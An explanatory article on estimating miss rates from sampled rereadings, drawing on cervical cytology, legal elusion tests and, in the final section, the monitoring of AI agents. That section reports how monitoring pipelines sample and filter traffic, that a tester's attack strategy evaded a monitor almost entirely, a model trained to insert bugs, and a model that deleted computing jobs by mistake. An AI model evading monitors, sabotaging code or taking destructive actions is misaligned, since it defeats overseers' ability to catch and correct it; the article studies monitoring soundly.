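*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. For each subgroup, *n* is the number of clean readings from that subgroup. If a laboratory has 10,000 clean readings and 500 come from one clinic, the upper limit on its false omission rate is 1 in 3,333 overall but 1 in 167 for that clinic. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent in a subgroup takes 300 clean readings, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 3,000.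 With 20 subgroups, at least one limit could easily be wrong by chance. Having 95 percent confidence in all 20 limits together requires using 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which doubles the number of readings needed.

Few laboratories can reread a separate minimum number of cases for every clinic, screener and type of abnormality. They have to decide in advance which subgroups matter enough for a separate minimum, and accept that they will know little about the others. When sampling fractions differ between subgroups, the overall estimate must be calculated with the weights described earlier.

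### Checking the results as they come in

The rule of three assumes that the laboratory chooses *n* beforehand and looks at the result once. In practice, supervisors look every week and react when the figures seem bad. An ordinary p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing were wrong, and Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They use a method called testing by betting, which allows any number of looks.

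Suppose a laboratory tolerates a false omission rate of 1 in 1,000 and wants to know whether the real rate is higher. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the rate is 5 in 1,000. Each miss multiplies the stake by 5 (0.005/0.001), and each clean reading multiplies it by about 0.996 (0.995/0.999). If the real rate is 1 in 1,000 or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The laboratory can therefore update the stake after every reading and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. Three misses within about the first 460 readings are enough to reach 20, as are four within about the first 860.

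A second bet can show that the rate is acceptably low. If the laboratory bets that the rate is zero, each clean reading multiplies the stake by 1/0.999, and the stake reaches 20 after 2,995 clean readings. This is the rule of three in another form. But a single miss reduces the stake to zero and ends the test. A more cautious bet on a rate of 1 in 5,000 needs about 3,740 clean readings, and a miss adds about 2,000 clean readings to that total instead of ending the test.

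The first bet responds slowly to misses that follow a long clean period. After 5,000 clean readings, its stake has shrunk so much that 13 misses in quick succession would only return it to about where it started. If the model deteriorated at that point, months could pass before the alarm went off. One version of Zhou and colleagues' method divides the initial stake among many bets that start at different times, so that some have lost little of their stake when the model deteriorates.

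The method was designed mainly for auditors who choose each case in light of earlier results. In the test on clinical notes, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate. In simulations with exam questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness lay could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. So few were enough only because the failures were common, and they would not be enough for misses that occur once in 1,000 cleared cases.

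Like any targeted sample, this kind of search cannot measure average performance. A search that finds no weakness also doesn't prove that a system is safe, since weak auditors in the simulations often passed systems that had a real weakness.

### Raising and lowering the sampling fraction

Factories have long adjusted how much they inspect according to what inspections find. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by the engineer H. F. Dodge. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, called the clearing number, are free of defects. The inspector then checks only a fraction of the items, but returns to checking all of them as soon as a defect turns up. *MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, uses the same scheme but also calls for a return to full inspection if production is interrupted for more than three operating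 days, or if the product's configuration or the stability of production changes. In AI triage, a new model version is the obvious counterpart of a changed configuration.

Under this plan, the second reader rereads more cases when the first reader misses more. With a clearing number of 300 and a fraction of 10 percent, the second reader would reread 13 percent of cleared cases in the long run if 1 in 1,000 were a miss, a third if 1 in 200 were, and 98 percent if 1 in 50 were. ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, defines the average outgoing quality limit as the highest average share of defects that a plan lets through at any incoming rate. Here the limit is about 0.37 percent, provided the second reader recognises every miss, and it is reached when the first reader's false omission rate is about 0.7 percent. Fewer misses get through at lower rates because the first reader makes fewer, and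 at higher rates because full inspection is triggered more often.

Going back to full rereading after a single miss makes sense for parts that should have no defects. In a cytology laboratory that clears 1 abnormal slide for every 200 cleared, it would cause constant disruption over errors that everyone expects. The bets described above offer a calmer rule. The laboratory first writes down the false omission rate it will tolerate. Prove AI observes that companies often know their sample size but have never set this figure, so they cannot say whether the sample is adequate. The laboratory can then adjust the fraction as follows:

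- For a new model version or type of case, it rereads everything until the stake on an acceptably low rate reaches 20.
- It then lowers the fraction, but never below the number of readings it needs for each important subgroup.
- If the stake on an unacceptably high rate reaches 5, it doubles the fraction. If the stake reaches 20, it rereads everything again and looks for the cause.
- A serious miss, such as a cancer, leads to an immediate search for similar cases, whatever the stakes are.

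The threshold of 5 is a matter of judgement. It allows up to a 20 percent chance of a false warning, which is acceptable when the only consequence is extra reading. The tolerated rate should be realistic. A laboratory that tolerates 1 percent and has a true rate of 0.5 percent needs around 2,000 readings on average to show that it meets its standard. If it tolerates only 0.1 percent, it will never be able to stop rereading every cleared case. Changes to the fraction reread should apply only to future cases, because the laboratory needs to know each case's original chance of selection. American laboratories cannot go below the legal minimum of 10 percent for slides cleared by people.

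### The cost of a reading and the cost of a miss

A random reading finds a miss with probability *ps*, so the laboratory needs an average of 1/(*ps*) readings to find one miss. With a false omission rate *p* of 0.5 percent and a sensitivity *s* of 70 percent, that is about 286 readings, or 24 to 48 hours of work at five to ten minutes per slide. With a sensitivity of 27 percent, it is 62 to 123 hours. In the six-centre trial, the tenth of slides that AutoPap scored highest contained 35 percent of the misses, so rereading those slides should take less than a third as long per miss found as rereading at random.

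Each randomly chosen case is as likely to be a miss as the last, so the value of catching misses this way does not fall as the laboratory rereads more. If one random rereading is worth its cost, so is rereading every cleared case. If it is not, the laboratory should reread only higher-risk cases. Catching misses therefore gives no reason to stop at 10 percent, but measuring the miss rate does, because halving the standard error takes four times as many readings, and at some point the extra precision would no longer change any decision.

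Extra reading can also harm patients if it raises the price of the test and some women skip it as a result. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* used a simulation to weigh this harm against the benefit of fewer misses. Reducing the miss rate from 15 to 5 percent would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women screened, but under moderate assumptions about how many women would skip the test, the regulations would prevent only 11. Random rescreening with *f* × *s* at 7 percent would lower a 15 percent miss rate only to about 14 percent. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction in the miss rate, that would prevent about 7 cancers per 100,000, before any effect of price.

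These calculations need a best estimate of the false omission rate, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95 percent upper limits to be cautious may backfire in later decisions. Suppose a company has a million cleared cases and has found no misses in 10,000 readings. The upper limit allows for 300 misses among the million, and a company that budgets for that many may spend heavily on problems it does not have. If comparable earlier audits found 2 misses in 20,000 readings, the combined record of 2 in 30,000 suggests about 67 misses. The upper limit is still the right figure for deciding whether the company can rule out a disaster.

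### The 10 percent rule in a small and a large laboratory

*Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* reports that Polish screening laboratories evaluated an average of 9,724 slides a year. If a laboratory of that size flags 600 slides and rereads a tenth of the rest, it will reread about 910 a year. At a false omission rate of 0.5 percent, about five of these will be misses. Even if the second reader recognises all five, chance alone leaves the true miss rate anywhere from about 3 to 16 percent. That range runs from as good as manual screening gets to not far from the 20 percent at which CDC suggests an investigation. To narrow it to between 4 and 11 percent, the laboratory would have to reread about 3,000 slides, a third of those it cleared. It could instead combine three years of results, if its staff and methods have stayed the same.

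A somewhat larger laboratory faces the same difficulty. *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* reports that one service reread 3,097 of its 31,914 slides in nine months and found seven errors in the initial reports. That suggests about 70 errors across all the slides, but the true number could plausibly be 30 or 150. The scheme was a weak way to catch errors, since it took over 400 readings to find each one and left roughly nine-tenths of them in place, although the study calls it worthwhile.

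In a laboratory that clears 300,000 slides a year, rereading a tenth means 30,000 readings. At the same false omission rate of 0.5 percent, they would contain about 150 misses and give an estimated range of about 0.42 to 0.58 percent. Most decisions require less precision than that, and 5,000 readings would give a range of 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Even with all 30,000 readings, a second reader who recognises 70 percent of the misses in the sample would leave about 1,400 of the file's 1,500 misses undetected. The other 25,000 readings would do more good in a targeted review or a quick look at every slide, but federal law does not let the laboratory use them that way. Their main use in a random sample is to compare screeners, but 1,000 readings for each of 30 screeners would contain only about five misses per person, too few to tell most of them apart.

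## Turning what reviewers find into a miss rate

Rereading a sample of cleared cases gives the laboratory a count, such as 5 misses among 940 slides. To turn that count into a miss rate, the laboratory needs to define a miss, choose the right total to divide by and allow for the reviewers' own errors. Laboratories have handled these steps so differently that two published rates may not be comparable.

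### Why published rates ran from under 1 to 93 percent

The 1997 review that reported this range, CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, lists the rescreening studies in a table. These are some of its entries:

| Smears reread | Counted as a miss | Negatives overturned | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two university medical centres, 19,474 consecutive smears | LSIL or worse | 2.0% | 30% |
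| State laboratory, random sample from one year | ASCUS or worse | 0.7% | 9.0–11.7% |
| Same laboratory, all smears from high-risk patients in one year | ASCUS or worse | 1.5% | not given |
| Same laboratory, smears from the five years before a finding of HSIL or cancer | ASCUS or worse | 13.6% | not given |
| Two teaching centres, 17 smears from the two years before such a finding | LSIL or worse | 64.7% | not given |
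| The same 17 smears | ASCUS or worse | 94.1% | not given |

The last two columns show the false omission rate and the miss rate. At both the state laboratory and the medical centres, the miss rate is 13 to 17 times the false omission rate. By either measure, the medical centres missed about three times as much as the state laboratory, even though they counted only LSIL or worse. Comparing the centres' false omission rate of 2.0 percent with the state laboratory's miss rate of 9.0 percent would wrongly suggest that the state laboratory missed more.

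Some authors have divided misses by a third total, which is misses plus all flagged women, including false alarms. May showed that this gives a miss rate of 30 percent for the 1964 data, compared with 59 percent when the denominator is misses plus only the flagged women who had the disease. The rate is halved because about 70 percent of the flagged women were false alarms. The example of 600 flagged slides and 50 misses avoids this problem because it assumes no false alarms. If follow-up had confirmed only 200 of the 600, the miss rate would be 50 / 250, or 20 percent, instead of 7.7 percent.

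The severity threshold matters about as much. In the 14 studies of quick rereading that Arbyn and Schenck pooled, reviewers found any abnormality in 0.18 percent of the slides, a low-grade lesion or worse in 0.07 percent and a high-grade lesion in 0.02 percent. Two laboratories with identical findings could therefore report numbers of misses that differ ninefold because they use different thresholds. The miss rate usually changes less, because a looser threshold also adds cases to the denominator. When May counted a milder cell change as abnormal, the estimated number of misses rose from 225 to 642, but the miss rate rose only from 59 to 70 percent. The miss rate has no clear meaning if a laboratory applies the looser threshold to its misses and the stricter one to its flagged cases.

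The state laboratory's three samples show the effect of selection because the threshold was the same for all of them. A second reading overturned 0.7 percent of randomly chosen negatives and 13.6 percent of negatives from women later found to have HSIL or cancer, a rate about 20 times as high. The 94.1 percent figure also comes from a look-back review, in which reviewers found something abnormal in 16 of 17 smears, so it doesn't show how often those laboratories missed an abnormal smear.

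### Hindsight, and what control slides reveal

A reviewer who knows that the woman developed cancer may also see abnormalities that a neutral reader would pass over. An audit can guard against this by hiding the earlier smears among ordinary ones. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit of 374 smears that laboratories had called negative up to three and a half years before a cancer diagnosis. Three senior pathologists independently read these smears and a larger set of control smears without knowing which were which. At least two of the three called 54.6 percent of the smears taken before a cancer diagnosis abnormal, but also 23.9 percent of 830 control smears originally called negative.

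That second figure is probably too high. The Polish programme flagged only 2.6 percent of its smears in 2010–2013, so if 23.9 percent of the negative ones had really been abnormal, it would have missed about 90 percent of all abnormal smears. The auditors drew the controls from laboratories that had cleared a smear that preceded a cancer. Those laboratories may have performed worse than average, but hardly by that much. More likely, the experts called too many slides abnormal. They knew the purpose of the audit, and Macios and colleagues suggest that this led them to expect many false negatives. Blinding hid which smears preceded a cancer, but it could not prevent the experts from being more suspicious of every smear.

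Subtracting the rate in the controls allows for this. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a smaller review, in which reviewers judged 27.1 percent of smears from women with cancer to be abnormal and none of 122 control smears. The Polish figure is twice as high, but the excess over the controls is similar, at 31 percentage points in the Polish review and 27 in the smaller one.

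Audits probably differ more because reviewers vary in how readily they call any slide abnormal than because some of them know the outcome. According to Macios and colleagues, reviewers in British and Irish audits knew about the cancers and still overturned only 37 to 46 percent of the earlier smears, a smaller share than the blinded Polish experts did. An audit without controls cannot measure how readily its reviewers call slides abnormal.

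### Second readers who also miss

Expectation has the opposite effect in routine rescreening, because reviewers know that a colleague has already cleared every slide. The resulting error may be large. In the AutoPap trial, manual rescreening missed 73 percent of the abnormal slides at the ASCUS threshold. At the LSIL threshold, which involved few slides, manual rescreening missed all of them and rescreening with AutoPap missed 58.8 percent.

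Renshaw and colleagues concluded that routine manual rescreening cannot be used to calculate a laboratory's miss rate. They argued that second readers miss most of what they are looking for, and that a laboratory cannot measure how much they miss. The trial could measure this because it put the same slides through two separate screening processes. In an ordinary laboratory, a slide that both readers wrongly clear looks the same as one they rightly clear. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* makes the same point, noting that rescreening of negative slides includes no controls.

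This is a strong objection to the usual calculation, but a laboratory can correct for the second reader's misses if it finds some way to estimate them. Suppose the second reader recognises a share *s* of the misses in a random sample, and the sample is a fraction *f* of the cleared slides. Then

estimated misses = misses found / (*f* × *s*),

and

miss rate = estimated misses / (confirmed abnormal cases flagged + estimated misses).

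In the running example, 5 misses among 940 of the 9,400 cleared slides gave a miss rate of 7.7 percent, assuming the second reader catches every miss. If the second reader catches only 70 percent of misses, the estimated total is 5 / (0.1 × 0.7), or about 71 misses. With 600 abnormal slides flagged, the miss rate is 71 / 671, or 10.6 percent.

| Share of misses the second reader recognises | Estimated misses among 9,400 cleared slides | Estimated miss rate |
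|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 7.7% |
| 70% | 71 | 10.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 14.3% |
| 27% | 185 | 23.6% |

The same five finds could come from a laboratory close to the best manual screening can achieve or from one that would have been investigated under CDC's standards. The bottom row uses the sensitivity from the AutoPap trial, which is itself uncertain. The second readers in that trial detected 11 abnormal slides, which implies about 41 to find. With numbers that small, their true sensitivity could plausibly have been from 14 to 43 percent, and the miss rate in the bottom row from 16 to 37 percent.

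*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* uses a simpler correction, which divides the uncorrected miss rate by the second reader's sensitivity. It gives a higher result than the full formula because it adds the extra misses to the numerator but not the denominator. The difference is small at a sensitivity of 70 percent (11.0 percent instead of 10.6) but larger at 27 percent (28.5 instead of 23.6), so the full formula is safer when second readers miss a lot.

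### False positives and adjudication

Second readers also call some normal slides abnormal. Nearly all of the 940 reread slides are normal, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would add about 9 false finds to the 5 real ones. A laboratory that accepted all 14 would estimate 140 misses and a miss rate of 19 percent. One percent may be optimistic, since Renshaw and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent for routine manual screening at the ASCUS threshold. That rate would produce more than 50 false finds.

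In principle, a laboratory can correct for this as well. If the second reader calls *k* of *n* slides abnormal and has a false-positive rate *q*, the estimated false omission rate is

(*k*/*n* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*).

With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 70 percent, 14 finds in 940 readings give a miss rate of 0.71 percent, or 67 misses. That is close to the 71 from the earlier calculation. But if the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, the estimate rises to 134 misses, and if it is 1.5 percent, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Few laboratories know their second readers' false-positive rate to within half a percentage point.

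Checking the finds directly is much better. In adjudication, a further reader examines every slide on which the first two disagreed and decides whether the first reader missed something. In the example, this adds only 14 readings to the 940. If the adjudicator correctly rejects the 9 spurious finds, the laboratory can go back to the simpler formula.

Adjudicators make mistakes too. The three Polish experts' agreement scored 0.27 for the pre-cancer smears and 0.14 for the controls, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All three gave different verdicts on 8.6 percent of the pre-cancer smears, though the only choices were normal, abnormal and unsatisfactory.

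Experts who review legal documents have similar trouble. According to Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a single expert would find roughly 65 percent of the relevant documents in a collection if a second expert's independent judgement served as the standard. A majority vote of three experts would find about 75 percent. Some of that improvement may reflect closer agreement with other experts, but a vote reduces the influence of one person's habits. A laboratory could have three people adjudicate its 14 disputed slides, which would cost far less than having them reread the whole sample.

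Adjudication can also remove genuine finds. If the second reader recognises 70 percent of misses and the adjudicator upholds 90 percent of those, the whole process recognises 63 percent, which is the figure to use for *s*. The adjudicator should not know who called a slide abnormal. The laboratory can mix some slides that both readers cleared in with the disputed ones, so that the adjudicator cannot assume every slide is suspicious. Grossman and Cormack warn that if reviewers know or can guess an earlier verdict, the estimate may be off by any amount in either direction.

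### Estimating what the second reader misses

The calculated miss rate depends on *s*, which a laboratory can estimate by planting known abnormal slides, having two people reread the same sample, or waiting to see which women develop disease.

Planting known cases, or seeding, is the most direct way to estimate the second reader's sensitivity. If a laboratory mixes 20 known abnormal slides into the rereading pile over several months and the second reader recognises 14, the estimated sensitivity is 70 percent. With only 20 slides, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. In the running example, that uncertainty gives an estimated miss rate between about 9 and 15 percent, before accounting for chance in the five finds.

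A larger problem is that planted slides are usually easier than real misses, which often hold few abnormal cells. Suppose a random sample contains 10 real misses and the second reader finds 5. If the same reader recognises 90 percent of the planted slides, the laboratory will divide 5 by 0.9 and estimate about 5.6 misses in the sample instead of 10. Planting slides also makes abnormal cases more common, which may keep the reader more alert than usual. The best slides to plant are ones that a first reader once cleared by mistake, with fresh labels and the same stain as the rest. The synthetic attack transcripts used to test AI monitors may also be unrealistic.

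Double reading uses only real cases. Two people independently reread the same sample, and after adjudication the laboratory compares the misses each reader found. If reader B finds 20 misses and reader A also found 14 of those, A's estimated sensitivity is 14 / 20, or 70 percent. If A found 21 in total, the estimated number of misses in the sample is 21 / 0.7, or 30. Together the readers found 27 different misses, which leaves about 3 that neither found.

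This calculation assumes that the misses B finds are no easier for A than the ones B overlooks, which is rarely true. Suppose a sample holds 40 misses, 20 of them easy and 20 hard, and each reader finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. On average, each reader will find 22 misses, and 17 of those will be found by both. The laboratory will put their sensitivity at 17 / 22, or 77 percent, and estimate that the sample holds 28 misses, when the real figures are 55 percent and 40. Readers with different training would probably overlook fewer of the same misses, and so might a person and a machine.

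A Montreal laboratory described in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* makes a similar comparison in routine work by doing the quick look before the main reading. One cytotechnologist spends 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and records a verdict without marking the slide. Another person, who doesn't see that verdict, then screens the slide in full, and pathologists settle any case that either reader found suspicious. The abnormal slides found in the full screening serve as controls for the quick look. If the full screening finds 600 and the quick look had flagged 360 of them, the quick look's sensitivity is 60 percent. If the quick look also caught 30 abnormal slides that the full screening missed, the full screening missed about 30 / 0.6, or 50, in total.

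The method provides hundreds of controls at no extra cost, and the quick reader does not know that anyone has cleared the slides. It still tends to overstate the quick reader's sensitivity, because the controls are slides that full screening caught, which are easier to spot on average than the ones it missed. Even so, it gives laboratories lower and more believable figures for their sensitivity than ordinary rescreening does, and is a better design for a laboratory that can reorganise its work.

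A miss rate can also be estimated from later cancer diagnoses, without a second opinion on the slides. *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* reports that, among Polish women screened in 2010–2012, 1,025 invasive cancers followed an abnormal smear within three years and 399 followed a normal one. The 399 make up 28 percent of the total, but this share is a distorted measure of the programme's miss rate for cancer. Treatment after an abnormal smear prevents many cancers, which shrinks the denominator and makes the programme look worse than it is. Some of the 399 smears also contained nothing to find. In the later Polish audit, the experts judged 24.3 percent of the smears taken before a cancer diagnosis to be truly normal and 12.6 percent unsatisfactory, perhaps because the brush had missed the lesion or the cancer had developed quickly.

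Outcome data can also leave out misses. Cancer registries don't include lesions that heal without treatment or haven't been diagnosed yet. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by examining a sample of women with negative smears soon after the test, but few have done so carefully. Nuovo, Melnikow and Howell, in *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening*, cite a review in which only 3 of 84 studies of the Pap smear had taken sufficient precautions against bias. Those three found sensitivities of 56, 53 and 29 percent. These figures are well below the 80 percent from large blinded rereading studies, probably partly because the three studies also counted lesions whose cells never reached the slide.

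Seeding and double reading usually overstate the second reader's accuracy, so the corrected miss rate is probably still too low. A laboratory that can do only one should probably seed with old misses, since it can start at once and avoid paying for a second full rereading. If cancer outcomes later suggest many more misses, the laboratory should reread those women's slides among controls to learn whether the errors came from the reading or the samples.

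### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when they search for evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and when there are hundreds of thousands of emails, lawyers use search terms or AI to choose which ones people read. In an elusion test, they draw a random sample from the documents left behind and count how many are relevant. The relevant share of the sample, called the elusion rate, is the same measure as the false omission rate. Lawyers also use the term recall, which is 100 percent minus the miss rate.

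Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that sampling the unselected documents is unavoidable, because checking the selected ones cannot put a useful limit on what the search missed. As with smears, the miss rate can be high even when the elusion rate is low, if relevant documents are rare.

In a patent dispute with O2COOL, Deal Genius read a random 2,397 of the emails its searches had left behind and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. In July 2023 a court-appointed special master, Favro, calculated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that about 530 relevant emails remained among 662,502. Because the sample turned up only two, the number could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 2,000. The miss rate also depends on how many relevant documents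 the company had already found. With 530 missed, it would be about 90 percent if the company had found only the 54 documents it handed over in March 2023, and around 20 percent if the count is the more than 2,000 it had handed over since the period for gathering evidence closed.

Before the order, Deal Genius had run an extra search term at O2COOL's request and found 28 more relevant documents. Favro questioned the test's reliability because the random sample had contained none of them. But their absence was no sign of a fault, because the sample covered only 0.4 percent of the emails and so had only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 28. The order to review the results of another search term was still sensible, because a targeted search is an easy way to find some of the several hundred relevant documents that the sample had suggested were there.

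Some legal teams stop reviewing when they think they have found most of the relevant documents, then check by sampling the rest. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, they use it to train the software further and test again later, repeating this until they pass. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes the review more likely to end on a sample that happens to look good. If an inadequate review has a 20 percent chance of passing each test and doesn't improve between tests, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A laboratory that keeps retraining an AI reader until a sample comes back clean has the same problem, and should report all its samples instead of only the last.

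The elusion test also overlooks documents that the software selected and a person then wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an e-discovery executive who has advised plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical case with five million documents:

| | Documents | Truly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
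| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the unread documents. It assumes that all 250,000 documents marked relevant are correct and adds the 80,000 relevant documents left unread, so recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 percent. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 percent.

The example is extreme, but real cases have shown large gaps too. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave, which ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. A generative AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents. A team of 24 people, working with older software that learned from their decisions, found 64 percent. According to ACEDS, the elusion test for the team's software had produced a recall estimate of 100 percent, because none of the documents sampled from the software's discards were relevant.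 The software had shown the missed documents to reviewers, who marked them irrelevant. A blinded expert discovered these errors by reading a random sample of the whole collection.

Courts in two large cases, over sexual assaults in Uber rides and the price of insulin, have refused to accept an elusion test alone and required samples from all three groups. The results still depend on how accurately people judge those samples. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, the manual for one AI review tool, says that the tool's calculations treat human decisions as correct when they differ from the AI's and do not check for human error, which amounts to setting *s* to 100 percent.

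Anyone measuring AI triage should therefore also reread a random sample of the flagged cases that people dismissed. Suppose a first reader flags 800 slides and clears 50 abnormal ones, and a pathologist confirms 600 of the 800 but wrongly dismisses another 20. The first reader's miss rate is 50 / 670, or 7.5 percent, which shows whether the triage system needs work. The miss rate that matters to patients is that of the whole process, which gives 70 of the 670 women with an abnormal smear a negative result, or 10.4 percent.

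### Misses that a person would have caught

When an AI system replaces a human reading, it wrongly clears some cases that a person would also have missed. Breast-screening researchers therefore distinguish gross misses, meaning all cancers among the mammograms the AI clears, from net misses, meaning only those a radiologist would have caught in normal practice.

Gross misses, meaning all the cancers the AI clears, can substantially exceed net misses, meaning those radiologists would have caught. When researchers applied an AI model to 114,229 past mammograms, a setting that removed 75 percent of the radiologists' caseload would have cleared 223 cancers, of which radiologists would have caught 141. A more cautious setting that removed 36 percent of the caseload would have cleared 49 cancers, of which radiologists would have caught 30. If radiologists used the time saved to find 30 percent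 more of the cancers in the remaining mammograms, the cautious setting would cause no additional misses overall, while the other would still cause 121. The 30 percent is an assumption, so a clinic that relies on it should check whether its radiologists do find more.

Net misses are the right measure for deciding whether to replace human readers, and gross misses for telling patients how far they can trust a negative result. A random sample of machine-cleared cases can be used to estimate both. If an ordinary reader rereads the sample in the usual time and adjudicators remove the false positives, the number of cancers left estimates net misses, which exclude cancers that an ordinary reader would overlook. Dividing that number by the reader's sensitivity gives an estimate of gross misses. The number will probably be too low if the reader knows that the machine cleared every case, so the clinic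 should mix the sampled cases into the normal caseload before anyone reads them.

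## What is known about the misses of AI agent monitors

AI companies have published some figures on how often their monitors flag test transcripts, but very little on how often the monitors clear real misbehaviour. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released any information about offline monitoring of their internal agents. Google and Meta also use internal agents, and both joined the pilot assessment in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The clearest counts of misses come from smaller studies of other AI judges.

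### From the monitor to a human reader

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic describes two monitors, both running on its model Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and covers most employees' use of the common agent setups. The other also reads the prompt, which holds the agent's instructions and the earlier steps of the run. It reads everything the first monitor flags, plus samples of the remaining traffic:

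- 25 percent of exchanges in the common setups in which the agent takes an action;
- 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use;
- 0.02 percent of all traffic.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the sampling rates in Anthropic's August report were unchanged, but the second monitor had moved to Opus 4.8. Because the monitor samples single exchanges, it is more likely to check some part of a long run than the rates suggest. A run of ten actions has a 94 percent chance of having at least one action sampled at a rate of 25 percent, but only a 2 percent chance at a rate of 0.2 percent.

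The second monitor flags about 1 percent of the traffic it reads. An automated stage then discards 95 percent of those flags, mainly to remove common false alarms, and summarises the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week. OpenAI's coverage is broader. The company said that its monitor, when running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and that more serious cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

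A harmful run can be missed at any stage, so the monitor's miss rate is only part of the total. Suppose a company monitors half of its traffic, the monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful runs it reads, the filter keeps 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of what reaches them. The company catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32 percent, of harmful runs, even though the monitor misses only 10 percent of those it reads.

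Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably be detected because it would attack more than once. If the model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is never more than about 37 percent, so it is more likely to attack either never or several times. If the company had a 32 percent chance of detecting each attack, it would notice at least one of six about 90 percent of the time. But this assumes that each attack is detected independently of the others. If all six are of a kind the monitor does not recognise, or happen in traffic it does not cover, they are no easier to notice than one.

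### Tests with synthetic attacks

Both companies use seeding to test the first reader, their AI monitor. They give it synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that such measurements could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

Anthropic's April results for the monitor that reads prompts vary widely with the test:

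| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Agents attempting a hidden side task, with extended reasoning | 97% |
| Hard benchmark cases | 87% |
| The same cases, late in a very long transcript | 63% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy found by a METR tester | about 0% |

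The real transcripts are the most relevant to ordinary use, but there are only seven, all from cases that somebody had already noticed. The monitor flagged 5 of the 7, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. An earlier version flagged 6 of the 7 but only 92 percent of the synthetic transcripts. The difference of one real transcript may be luck, but a better score on synthetic attacks doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses in practice.

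The METR result shows what a determined tester can achieve in three weeks, not how often an agent would find the same weakness. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless the prompt describes them. In one of the tests, Anthropic's staff audited a model that colleagues had trained to insert bugs into code. The audit missed the problem, but the monitor flagged the harmful behaviour.

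GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how many then reach a person through the later filters. Anthropic's April update describes one small test of this, in which staff mixed five attack transcripts into a day's traffic and the second stage passed on four. With so small a sample, the true share of attacks that the second stage passes on could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring whether the changes make them discard more real attacks. It had not tested the second stage for the monitor that reads only the agent's output.

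At this stage, the pipeline failed to bring at least two real incidents to a researcher's attention, probably because the second stage favours the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. In both, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor had flagged both, so an elusion test on the transcripts it cleared would have found neither. To find them, the company would also have to sample the discarded flags.

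Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers treated some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. These environments were tasks for training models, but reviewers of agent transcripts face the same temptation to dismiss flags when most turn out to be harmless.

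### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that we learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and 8 of the subtle ones, and employees flag 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor has then caught everything that employees caught but missed 72 percent of the cases, and double reading of smears has the same weakness.

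GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the fraction of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

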